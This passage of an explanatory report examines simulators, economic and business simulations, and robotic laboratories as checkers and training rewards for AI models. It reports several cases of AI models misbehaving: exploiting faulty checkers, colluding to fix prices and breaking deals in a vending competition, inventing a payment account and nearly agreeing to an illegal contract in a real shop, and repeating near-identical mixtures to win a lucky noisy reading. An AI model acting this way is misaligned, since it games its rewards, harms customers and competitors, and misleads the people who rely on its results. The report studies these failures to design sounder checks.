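The cycle works well for faults that are easy to see, such as floating panels. It would be much harder to notice a fault that made a normal-looking design seem 3% better than it is, which is about the size of the final improvement. The calculation also covered only direct sunlight on one summer day, so designs this close could rank differently under ordinary conditions.

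Examining behaviour as well as scores can help with flawed rewards too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a test on simulated humanoid robots in which a system revised its rewards using only numerical results. Its robots scored 0.47 for following the instructions, compared with 0.70 for a different system that also analysed images of the robots' behaviour. But the language model GPT-4.1 assigned those scores, so a model's judgment was again part of the check.

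### The sim-to-real gap

A solution that works in a simulator may fail in the real world even if it doesn't exploit an obvious fault in the simulator. This loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap. Suppose a robot must push a block so that it slides exactly 1 metre. The block slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is its starting speed, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a simulator with μ = 0.4, the robot learns to start the block at 2.8 m/s. If the real floor has μ = 0.3, a block started at that speed slides 1.33 metres.

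One remedy is to vary the simulator's parameters at random during training, so the robot can't rely on one exact value. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite a 2019 project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, as evidence that skills learned this way can transfer to a real robot. But no single push will slide the block 1 metre on every floor. Randomisation helps only if the robot can react, for instance by sensing how quickly the block slows down, or if one action works well enough across the whole range of values.

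The range also has to include the real conditions. Varying the friction doesn't prepare a robot for a carpet that bunches up in front of the block if the simulator treats every floor as rigid. But if the range is very wide, the robot has to cope with conditions it will never meet and may learn an overcautious strategy.

Another remedy is to score the same work in several simulators and distrust results that differ between them. The slivers in the solar designs would probably lose their advantage in a simulator that traced light differently. Prabhudesai and colleagues made such comparisons easier by having language models transfer some of their entities from MuJoCo to Nvidia's Omniverse. The transfer worked for every entity that Omniverse's physics engine supports. But simulators often share assumptions, such as perfectly rigid objects, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right. When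 they disagree, it takes other evidence to tell which one is wrong.

To find a simulator's faults, developers could build a few of the best designs, measure how they perform, and correct the simulator where its predictions fail. A small sample may still miss a rare fault. If 1 in 20 of the top designs exploits a fault, testing 20 chosen at random will miss it about 36% of the time.

Few physical tests could keep up with a language model that proposes thousands of designs during training. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that occasional accurate checks don't reliably stop a model from exploiting a faulty checker. Physical tests are therefore more useful for finding the simulator's faults and deciding when to stop training than for replacing the simulator's score.

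### Where no fast, faithful simulator exists

For some phenomena, scientists know the equations but can't solve them quickly enough. Turbulent flow contains swirls of many sizes, and a full simulation has to represent even the smallest. The computation required grows roughly with the cube of the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's momentum with its viscosity, so raising this number tenfold requires about a thousand times as much computation. Engineers use faster models that approximate the small swirls, but these can be unreliable for unfamiliar shapes. In chemistry, the computation required by an exact, general method for calculating how electrons behave grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

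In chaotic systems, tiny differences at the start grow into large differences in the outcome, so no simulator can predict the exact position of a double pendulum far ahead or the weather on a particular day next year. A simulator can still estimate how often different outcomes occur, so it can check a claim about averages better than a claim about one event.

Cracking, wear and friction depend on small details of a material that developers rarely measure. Two parts made from the same drawing may break at different loads. A simulator can represent typical behaviour, but it can't determine which part will fail first without information about each part's flaws.

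RLVP's tests are also much simpler than most engineering problems. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues leave for future work complex shapes, equations with random terms, and systems that combine several kinds of physics. Simulators exist for many of these, but they are often too slow to score a design on every training attempt.

The gap is widest in biology because researchers don't have a complete list of the reactions in a human cell or their rates. A simulator of a drug's effects therefore has to leave out or guess parts of the system. More computing power can't supply those missing facts, or the ones missing from simulators of people and markets.

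## Economic and social simulators as checkers

Simulators of people and markets can score work that no physics engine covers, such as running a shop or setting a tax. But their rules are less well established than those of a physics engine, which approximates laws that experiments have confirmed. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that what happens next in an economy depends on people's beliefs and incentives, which change as the economy changes. The designer of an economic simulator therefore has to assume how people will respond.

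Data on past behaviour can't fully justify that assumption. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship measured under one policy may break down under another, because people adjust to the new policy. This is known as the Lucas critique, and taxes provide an example. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, discuss a standard formula for the best tax rate on an extra dollar of income:

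rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight society gives to extra income for high earners, and a describes how quickly incomes thin out at the top. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's taxable income rises when they keep 1% more of each extra dollar. Suppose G is 0, a is 2, and economists measure e as 0.25 while the tax rate is 40%. The formula then gives a best rate of 67%. But at 67% people have more reason to work less or shelter their income. If e rises to 0.5, the best rate is 50%, and a simulator that kept e at 0.25 would give its top score to a rate that is too high.

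Training a model against a simulator invites this error, because the training searches for strategies that differ from those in the data.

### Who plays the people

In the simplest economic simulators, the designer writes fixed rules for demand, prices and costs. Others use rules fitted to real data. In a newer type, language models simulate the people.

Karten and colleagues combine the last two approaches. Their simulated workers' earning power follows US census data, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, plays up to 100 of these workers, who have different jobs and attitudes. Each worker chooses how many hours to work, and a planner, also played by the model, proposes tax rates. The workers can respond to every new rate, so the simulator doesn't need a fixed elasticity, but it does assume that a small language model changes its working hours much as people would. In one version, the model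 also judges whether each worker is satisfied with the tax, and dissatisfaction lowers the welfare score. A planner trained on this score would partly learn Llama's predictions of what an entrepreneur or a teacher would want, so much of the check again depends on a model's judgment.

A model's judgment can also enter a simulated market that runs on fixed rules. In the vending-machine simulator Vending-Bench, equations determine how much customers buy, but GPT-4o chooses the numbers in them. Han and colleagues surveyed the field and found few simulators that researchers keep in line with real observations.

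### How a simulated business produces a score

Backlund and Petersson (2025) built *Vending-Bench* at Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company. A language model gets $500 to run a simulated vending machine. It pays a daily fee of $2, orders stock by email and sets prices. Each day a program adjusts each product's normal sales for price, day of the week, season, weather and the variety on offer, then adds random noise. For example, if a snack normally sells 10 units a day at $2 and has a price elasticity of −2, raising the price by 25% to $2.50 would cut sales by about half, to 5. The score is the model's final net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

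To train on this score, a developer could run the simulation several times and reinforce the runs that finished above average. One run used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours, so a group of eight would use about 200 million tokens to produce eight scores. Every action in a run would also share the same score. If a model set its prices well but later failed to restock, training could discourage the good pricing along with the mistake.

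Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907, while the one human who tried the task finished with $844. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude tried to restock before its order had arrived, decided to close the business, and then tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee continued.

The scoring rule was also flawed because it counted unsold goods at full cost. In the run with the highest net worth, Claude kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from storage. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the second version counts only the cash balance after a simulated year. It also adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in this version.

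Another version has several models run competing vending machines. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in one test, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models emailed one another to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Price fixing between real competitors is generally illegal. Rewarding profit alone would teach a model to fix prices whenever that raised its profit, even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones.

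*EcoGym* (2026) tests whether success in one business carries over to others. It simulates a vending business, a freelancer who must earn money without burning out, and an online content platform that loses users unless the operator intervenes. The model isn't told the rules that link its actions to the results. The table shows averages over three to five runs.

| Model | Vending: net worth | Freelancing: income | Platform: daily users |
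|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | $11,272 | $2,697 | 1,396 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | $2,125 | $286 | 1,210 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1,844 | $242 | 1,595 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1,062 | $1,434 | 1,096 |

No model led in all three businesses. Claude was best at running the platform, but as a freelancer it earned less than a tenth of what Gemini did. A high score in one simulator is therefore weak evidence of general business skill.

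*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses more real data. The model runs a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses abroad. Products, prices, minimum orders and delivery times come from Alibaba.com listings, and tariffs follow real changes in US–China trade policy. The model starts with $80,000, and its score is its final net worth, with unsold stock counted at a discount. Fifteen models were run ten times each. Their average scores ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, and 51% of all runs lost money. The best expert-written strategy used only information available to the models and reached $436,195.

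Pan and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts would earn more money. They replaced one part of a shop's strategy with neglect or misuse and kept the rest fixed. Prices that covered all costs beat extreme markups by about $50,000, and choosing products by evidence of demand beat buying only the cheapest ones by about $64,000. These results make the scores more credible, although a model could still find other shortcuts during training. The main comparison also used one set of market conditions, so a model trained on it might learn only that market.

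Business Arena can also make the training signal more precise by tracing gains and losses back to individual actions. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash earned a 31.5% margin on a product whose delivery costs it had worked out, and lost 37% on another whose delivery costs it had underestimated. A single score for the run would hide this difference. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several other business simulators, most of which still rely mainly on the final financial result.

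### A real shop

In *Project Vend*, a real-world follow-up to Vending-Bench, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account it had invented. Employees also talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its employee discount, Claude announced that it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days.

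Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. Customers in the original Vending-Bench couldn't exploit this weakness, because they never spoke to the model and an equation determined what they bought. A simulator without persuasive customers could therefore give a high score to a model that would give away its stock in a real shop.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes the second phase, in which newer Claude models could see what each item had cost and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Employees could still manipulate Claude. Claude and a second AI agent acting as its chief executive were ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids, until an employee intervened. Claude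 also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

The comparison between the simulated and real shops is loose. The real shop's customers were Anthropic employees, who enjoyed testing the system and weren't typical shoppers. The models and tools also changed between phases, so the improvement has no single clear cause. But the real shop exposed behaviour that the original simulator left out.

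### Testing whether a simulated economy is realistic

Researchers often test how realistic a simulated economy is by comparing it with real statistics. In *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware LLM-Driven Generative System*, Chen and Chen (2026) had language models play 100 people with different ages, jobs and incomes. The researchers measured how closely the ups and downs of figures such as GDP matched real data, and how often the simulation got the timing of booms and recessions right.

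Chen and Chen's system scored 81.5% for volatility, compared with 51.8% for simple rules and 75.8% for simpler language-model agents. It matched 42.5% of turning points with daily steps and 70.9% with yearly steps. These percentages are hard to interpret because Chen and Chen define the measures only in general terms. The language models' training data may also have included accounts of past recessions, which could help them match the timing without modelling the cause.

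Even if a simulator matched overall volatility perfectly, the Lucas critique would still apply. Many different assumptions about individuals can produce the same volatility but may predict different responses to a new tax. A better test would compare simulated and real responses to the same policy change.

A simulation's design can also create the result that researchers then attribute to a policy. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, found this in their own simulated hotel market, where language models played buyers and sellers. They tested two safeguards together, one that stopped sellers from asking about a buyer's budget and one that stopped them from forcing optional extras, such as breakfast, into the basic price. The safeguards seemed to increase welfare (the buyer's gain plus the seller's profit).

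But the sellers with safeguards had also used a different offer format. They listed extras separately, and a program picked the best combination for the buyer. The other sellers could offer only one package, which the buyer had to accept or reject. Zhu and Chang then gave both groups the same format and buyer program. The table shows the change in welfare with both safeguards.

| Model size | Original simulation | Same format for both groups | 95% interval for the second result |
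|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

Most of the apparent benefit for the two smaller models came from the format. The largest model's result was also unstable. Zhu and Chang repeated the conversations three times for the four buyers with the biggest gains, and the average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3.

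This is a problem of construct validity, which concerns whether a simulation actually contains the thing it claims to measure. Zhu and Chang propose four checks:

1. The simulated people respond to their incentives.
2. The groups differ only in the policy under test.
3. The result holds up when the simulation is repeated.
4. The accounts include everyone's gains and losses.

Zhu and Chang's language-model sellers didn't clearly pass the first check. In a very small test, telling a seller to pursue profit more aggressively reduced its average profit from 57.5 to 33.8. The fourth check matters because a lower price can just move money from seller to buyer. When Zhu and Chang replaced the language-model sellers with two fixed programs, the safeguards gave buyers an extra 44.0 with either program. But welfare fell by 24.5 with the seller that maximised profit and rose by 18.7 with the one that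 forced buyers to take wasteful extras.

Zhu and Chang conclude that their evidence, which comes from one simulated market and small models, can't show whether the safeguards work. The format error would still be just as serious in training. A model that wrote market policies for the original simulation could have earned its reward by changing how sellers list their extras, while its proposed safeguard did nothing.

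### When a language model runs the environment

Some developers have a language model simulate the whole environment. The model reads each action, writes the environment's response and tracks what has changed. This takes less work than programming every rule, but the model can report changes that didn't happen or omit ones that did. Researchers call the buildup of omitted changes over a long simulation "state drift".

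*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 400 actions in 167 environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. Each model received the correct current state and the action's code, then predicted the response and the new state. A program ran the code to get the right answer.

The models gave the correct state 99–100% of the time when nothing should have changed, but only 10–23% of the time when something should have. Accuracy was 36–72% for a single change and at most 4% for five. These figures overstate the number of serious errors because the test required an exact match and some changes, such as the time of a transaction, were impossible to predict from the input.

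For four of the models, when an action should have changed at least three things and the predicted state was wrong, the response was still exactly right in 50–64% of cases, which hid the error. In a simulated shop, for example, a customer could receive a message confirming a refund while the shop's balance stays the same. The model in training would get no sign of the error, and its final profit would be too high.

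Liu, Hui and colleagues describe state drift but didn't measure it, because every test started from a correct state. Drift could be serious. If a simulator updates the state correctly 95% of the time and never repairs an error, the state has only an 8% chance of still being correct after 50 steps.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained for this task got 45.3% of all states right, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models. It still failed on most actions with many changes. These environments had explicit code, so the results don't show how well a model would simulate an economy, where many rules are unwritten. But they support designs like Vending-Bench's, where a language model writes the suppliers' emails and a program keeps track of the cash and stock.

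### Are these simulators worth training on?

Pan and colleagues argue that a live business is a poor place to first test a model, because its mistakes could waste money, mislead customers or break the law, and nobody can repeat the test under identical market conditions. In the simulator Business Arena, a developer can save the state of a shop, try two different prices from that state and compare the results. The simulator can also compress months of trading into a much shorter run, so a model can learn from the delayed effects of its decisions without harming anyone.

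Those comparisons are reliable only if the simulator's assumptions about people are accurate. If simulated customers tolerate high prices more than real ones do, the experiment will favour the wrong price however many times the developer repeats it. Backlund and Petersson also warn that many scenarios where AI is dangerous involve the ability to acquire money and resources, so training models to do well on Vending-Bench could increase the risk it was meant to measure.

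The experiments with Vending-Bench, EcoGym and Business Arena tested existing models without training them in the simulators, so they provide no direct evidence that skills learned there transfer to real businesses. Project Vend provides no direct evidence either, since Anthropic didn't train a model specifically as a shopkeeper. A direct test would be to train a model in a simulated shop, randomly assign the trained and untrained versions to similar real shops, and compare their profits.

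Developers could test the simulator itself more cheaply by having it predict how a 20% price increase will change sales of a drink, then raising the price in half of a group of real vending machines. An accurate prediction would support using the simulator to predict the effects of similar price changes, but not how customers respond to haggling or how competitors respond to a price war.

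## Laboratory experiments as checkers

A simulator is only as accurate as the equations and measurements behind it, but an experiment avoids this limit. If a model proposes a new recipe for a chemical, a laboratory can follow the recipe and measure the yield, even if nobody fully understands the reaction.

Researchers automated this kind of test long before language models could suggest recipes. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes two robotic systems that he helped to build. Adam, from the 2000s, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between those hypotheses, and ran the experiments. Eve, from 2015, searched for drug candidates and used each set of results to choose the next compounds to test. King sees Eve as the origin of today's self-driving laboratories, which choose, run and analyse physical experiments within a defined field.

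King also argues that nature is honest. Measurements may be noisy, but the physical world doesn't try to mislead anyone the way a business rival might. But the checker also includes the instrument and the program that interprets its readings, and a model could learn to exploit errors in either.

### The closed loop

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. The task was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. It combines DNA that encodes the protein with lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and a mixture of chemicals. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop with six steps:

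1. GPT-5 proposed 78 mixtures for a plate with 384 small wells, with four copies of each mixture. The other wells held controls and samples with known amounts of protein.
2. A program checked that the laboratory could physically make the plate, for instance that it had the ingredients and that the volumes were within limits.
3. Ginkgo's software turned the design into instructions for robots.
4. The robots mixed the ingredients and kept the plate at 30°C, usually for 20 hours.
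5. An instrument measured the green light from each well. The test protein glows, so the samples with known amounts could be used to convert brightness into grams of protein per litre.
6. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed new plates.

A model can read such results in its prompt and use them to choose better experiments, which leaves its weights unchanged. A developer can also turn the results into rewards and update the weights, so that the model keeps what it learned and may apply it to other tasks. Smith and colleagues demonstrated the first approach. They describe their data as sufficient "to support reinforcement learning" but don't report training a model on it.

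### What GPT-5 achieved

GPT-5's best mixture made protein for $422 a gram. The cheapest published recipe, from Olsen and colleagues in 2025, cost $698, so the reduction was 40%. The cost of a gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it makes:

published recipe: $1,676 / 2.4 ≈ $698

GPT-5's best mixture: $1,283 / 3.04 ≈ $422

The cost of a litre fell by 23% and the amount of protein rose by 27%, and each change accounts for about half of the saving. Most of the fall in the cost of a litre probably came from Ginkgo's standard protocol rather than from GPT-5. The protocol used less lysate and DNA, which made up more than 90% of the published recipe's cost, and by the paper's figures this accounts for about four fifths of the fall. GPT-5 contributed by finding cheaper combinations of the other chemicals that worked well with less lysate and DNA.

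After the third of the six rounds, Ginkgo's staff also switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the lysate. For the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and Olsen and colleagues' paper. Performance then jumped, but we can't tell from the study how much each change contributed. The comparison with the published recipe also relies on Olsen and colleagues' measurements, so differences between the two laboratories could explain part of the gain.

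The experiments used very small volumes. Mixtures usually made much more protein in 2-millilitre tubes than in the plates, probably because more oxygen reached them in the tubes. People tested promising mixtures in tubes by hand. The table compares the six best.

| Mixture | Cost per gram in tubes | Protein in tubes (g/L) | Protein in 384-well plates (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published recipe | $698 | 2.39 | about 0.25 |
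| A | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| B | $425 | 3.01 | 0.33 |
| C | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
| D | $446 | 2.92 | 0.49 |
| E | $466 | 2.77 | 0.78 |
| F | $470 | 2.75 | 0.53 |

Mixture A was the cheapest in tubes but made the least protein of the six in plates, where a gram would have cost about $4,400. Real experiments can therefore have a problem similar to the sim-to-real gap, because candidates may rank differently in a quick, small-scale test than under the conditions that matter.

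OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work optimised production of only one protein, sfGFP, in one system. When Smith and colleagues used mixture E to make twelve other proteins, a standard test detected six of them and another test detected nine.

OpenAI reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. The paper's figures for each round add up to 480 plates and 28,008 mixtures, although the paper gives the total for those plates as 29,527. The work took six months. The last three rounds took two of those months, or about three weeks each, though a single reaction usually took less than a day.

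### What people still did

Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also bought chemicals that GPT-5 suggested and changed solutions that the robots couldn't dispense accurately. GPT-5 chose the mixtures within these limits. Only two of its 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, so the plate made no protein.

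The study was also a small test of self-judgment. In the first three rounds, a language model playing the role of a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs before the laboratory ran them. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and results kept improving in two later rounds without scores. Smith and colleagues couldn't establish whether the scores predicted better designs.

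An experiment also tests how much protein a mixture makes more directly than it tests why. GPT-5's explanation for the effect of spermidine, a cheap additive, was that it increases protein production by stabilising the molecules involved. In the last round, mixtures with spermidine made a median of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 without it. But GPT-5 may have added spermidine to mixtures that were better in other ways, so a fair test would compare the same mixtures with and without it. Smith and colleagues describe GPT-5's explanations, including this one, as plausible but say they need further experiments.

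### Is the model learning from the results?

The usual way to choose experiments in a self-driving laboratory is Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model to predict the outcome of each possible experiment and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks an experiment whose predicted outcome is good, very uncertain, or some of both. The GPT-5 study doesn't include a comparison with this method.

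*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with Bayesian optimisation on a task using food colouring. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water and measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The goal was to match the readings of a target mixture. Each method had 48 attempts at three targets. Claude could write and run code but wasn't told that the task involved colours.

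| Target | Attempts needed, Claude | Attempts needed, Bayesian optimisation | Smallest error, Claude | Smallest error, Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 | 0.0030 | 0.0055 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 | 0.0081 | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 11 | not reached | 0.0100 | 0.0292 |

Claude was faster on all three targets, though Bayesian optimisation eventually got closer on the second. Part of Claude's lead came from how each method started. Bayesian optimisation began with 12 random mixtures. Claude began with equal parts of all four liquids and then tried each liquid by itself, and it matched two of the targets before Bayesian optimisation would have finished its random mixtures. Each method had only one run per target, so some of the difference may also be due to chance. Two of the paper's five authors work for the robot's manufacturer.

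The two methods can also work together. In *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation, which chooses most of the experiments. In one test, a machine pumped chemicals through a reactor under a lamp to attach a carbon atom with three fluorine atoms to another molecule. The agent chose the first six experiments to cover a wide range of conditions, and the best yield was 30.0%. In the next 14, Bayesian optimisation balanced yield against the use of chemicals and light, and the best yield rose to 48.5%. The operator then asked to optimise for yield alone, and three more experiments raised it to 58.8%.

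The 23 experiments took five days and eight hours, but the machine was in use for only 34 hours. Most of the rest was nights and a long stop to prepare the hardware. An earlier campaign directed by people had reached a yield of 70.9% in 50 experiments, and 63.9% by the time it had spent as much on materials as the agent's campaign. The agent's campaign cost 13% less overall, including $110 for the language models, but it didn't find a better yield, partly because it used most of its experiments on two goals.

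Neither study shows how much the language model itself learned from the measurements, because a model can also choose good experiments from what it already knows about chemistry. Möller and colleagues cite a study in which agents did about equally well when their measured results were randomly shuffled, so they were relying on prior knowledge. Adding a formal step for choosing experiments made the real results useful. Claude's success at the dye task is harder to explain by prior knowledge, because its instructions hid the subject. GPT-5 knew what it was mixing, so repeating its campaign with shuffled results would help show whether it learned from the measurements.

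Möller and colleagues also cite a catalyst study in which people outperformed a language model given the same budget of 160 experiments. The model tested a narrow range of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

### When a measurement is not yet a verdict

The dye experiment showed that an accurate measurement can leave out something important. For the second target, Claude and Bayesian optimisation both matched the three readings, but their final mixtures were visibly different colours, because two mixtures can absorb the same amount of light at three wavelengths and different amounts at others.

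A much larger dispute concerned A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported the lab's first results. According to Chemistry World (2024), the team said that A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

A-Lab's robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays. The positions and heights of the peaks in the resulting pattern depend on how the atoms are arranged. A program compared the pattern with those expected from the target and other materials, and counted the attempt as a success if it estimated that more than half of the product was the target.

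Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 36 claimed successes and found four types of error, with some compounds affected by more than one:

- In 24 cases, there was no evidence that the atoms were arranged in the predicted order, and a disordered version of the compound was already known.
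- In 18 cases, the predicted pattern fitted the measurements very poorly.
- In 8 cases, the analysis used a different structure from the one predicted.
- In 3 cases, the program had identified the compound correctly, but other researchers had already reported it.

The first error concerns how different atoms are arranged in a crystal. Magnesium and nickel atoms each have their own positions in an ordered crystal, but occupy the same positions at random in a disordered one. A-Lab's target, Mg₃NiO₄, was ordered, which should have produced an extra peak in the X-ray pattern, but the peak was missing.

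The size of the crystal's repeating unit also pointed to a known material. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the unit shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, which gives a nickel share of:

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

The Mg₃NiO₄ sample looks like an ordinary disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides with the same overall composition, in which a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. Another target, made of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen, has ordered and disordered versions, one of which was already known. Their X-ray patterns are almost identical, so even a perfect fit couldn't show which one A-Lab had made.

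Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied to early criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he provided more data to support the results. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, explaining that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, and not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and concluded that the platform had been right about 36 of 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. These 36 compounds are a separate count from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. Independent reviewers assessed the reanalysis, but the two sides still disagree about what A-Lab made.

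If Leeman and colleagues are right, using A-Lab's original analysis as a reward would have been risky. A model could have earned the reward by proposing ordered versions of known disordered compounds, which are easy to make. Because the error in the analysis is systematic, training would have made such proposals more common. Leeman and colleagues recommend that researchers test whether known materials explain the measurements equally well before accepting a material as new, and a checker used in training should do the same.

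### Noise and replicates

Measurements also vary when nothing important has changed. Early in the GPT-5 study, the standard deviation across copies of the same mixture on a plate was often more than 40% of the average. After Ginkgo changed some of the solutions, it was typically 17%.

Repeating a measurement, known as using replicates, reduces random error. The standard error of an average is:

s / √n

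Here s is the standard deviation of a single measurement and n is the number of replicates. With s = 17% and four replicates, the standard error is 8.5%. Halving it to 4.25% takes 16 replicates, which reduces the number of mixtures that fit on the same plate from 78 to 19.

Suppose one mixture is truly 10% better than another. With four replicates of each, the standard error of the difference between them is 17% × √(2/4) ≈ 12%, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, the worse mixture will look better about 20% of the time. With 16 replicates of each, this falls to about 5%.

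Noise is more misleading when researchers pick the best of many candidates. If all 78 mixtures on a plate were equally good, the best would still appear about 20% better than average, because measurement error usually raises the top result. Smith and colleagues reduced this risk by retesting their best mixtures, but some results were still uncertain. For example, the eight copies of mixture E in plates averaged 0.78 grams per litre with a standard deviation of 0.58, so the standard error was about 0.21.

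A model can also exploit random error deliberately. Once Claude concluded that most of its remaining error in the dye task was noise, it repeated almost identical mixtures to try to get a lucky reading. In one campaign it ran simulations to find the best way to do this. Scoring the average of several fresh measurements, instead of the best single reading, avoids rewarding this behaviour.

### Batch effects and instrument faults

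More replicates don't help with an error that they all share. Ginkgo's plates usually stayed in the incubator for 20 hours, but some stayed for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and others had six hours with shaking. New deliveries of ingredients can also shift the results. These are batch effects. If such differences shift a plate's results by a typical 10%, the total error with four replicates is:

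√(10² + 8.5²) ≈ 13%

With 16 replicates on the same plate it is still about 11%, and adding more cannot bring it below 10%. Spreading the replicates over several plates would reduce it, as would comparing each mixture with a standard mixture on the same plate. From the fourth round, GPT-5 also received the actual incubation times, the ingredients' lot numbers and the results of the controls, which could help it recognise these effects.

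Instrument faults can do more damage because they may look like real results. In another test, Möller and colleagues' agent tried to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets met a surface at an angle of 65°. The agent's program recorded every failed evaluation as 180°, the worst possible result.

The first failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the machine couldn't make. After that, Bayesian optimisation kept its next eight suggestions below 20% ethanol. Later, a light behind the droplet shifted slightly, and the camera software failed on two mixtures with 30–36% ethanol. The program recorded these as the worst results, although they were close to the best so far.

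The agent eventually identified the mistake and treated failed measurements as missing data. The best angle in the test, 67.8°, came from a mixture with the most ethanol the machine could handle, so the false readings had pushed the search away from the right region. A person found the lighting problem because the agent had no access to the images.

However, a result of zero can be genuine. The first reaction in the flow-chemistry campaign had a yield of 0%, which could have meant that the instrument had missed the product. When the operator asked the agent to investigate, it examined the raw spectrum and found a strong signal from another substance but no peak where the product should have been, which confirmed that the reaction had failed. This kind of investigation is impossible if the checker stores only the final number.

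### Experiments as a training reward

An experimental result can be used as a reward without new mathematics. A mixture's score can be the amount of protein it makes, and the update then favours mixtures that score above their group's average. If the mixtures in a group share a plate, subtracting that average also removes any batch effect that adds the same amount to each result.

The choice of score matters more. In the Ginkgo study, one of GPT-5's answers was a design for a whole plate. Rewarding the plate's average result would teach the model to fill plates with slight variations on a safe mixture. The model would explore more if the reward were the best result on the plate, but it would also benefit from lucky errors. Retesting the best mixture before assigning the reward would reduce that benefit.

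With one reward per plate, the six rounds would have provided only 480 scored answers. Scoring each mixture separately would have provided about 28,000, still far fewer than the 80,000 answers R-Zero's Solver gave in a single round.

The measurement would also need protection, because Ginkgo measured protein by its green light and a model might learn to raise the reading by adding an ingredient that glows. A reading taken before the reaction starts would catch an ingredient that already glows, but not one that begins to glow later. Testing some of the highest-scoring reactions with a second method that doesn't depend on light would catch both.

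Periodic Labs, which launched publicly in 2025, plans to build autonomous laboratories in which models propose experiments and learn by reinforcement learning, with the experimental results as the reward. Its founders are Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind and one of the researchers behind A-Lab. The company is starting with the physical sciences, and one of its goals is to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Its launch announcement included no experimental results.

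A convincing test would train a model on experimental results from one set of materials or proteins, then compare it on a new set with the same model without that training, giving both the same number of experiments. If the trained model found better candidates, it would have learned something more general than a few designs that worked in the first set. A third model, trained on shuffled results, would show whether the improvement came from the measurements or just from practice at writing valid designs.

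## What users do as a measure of success

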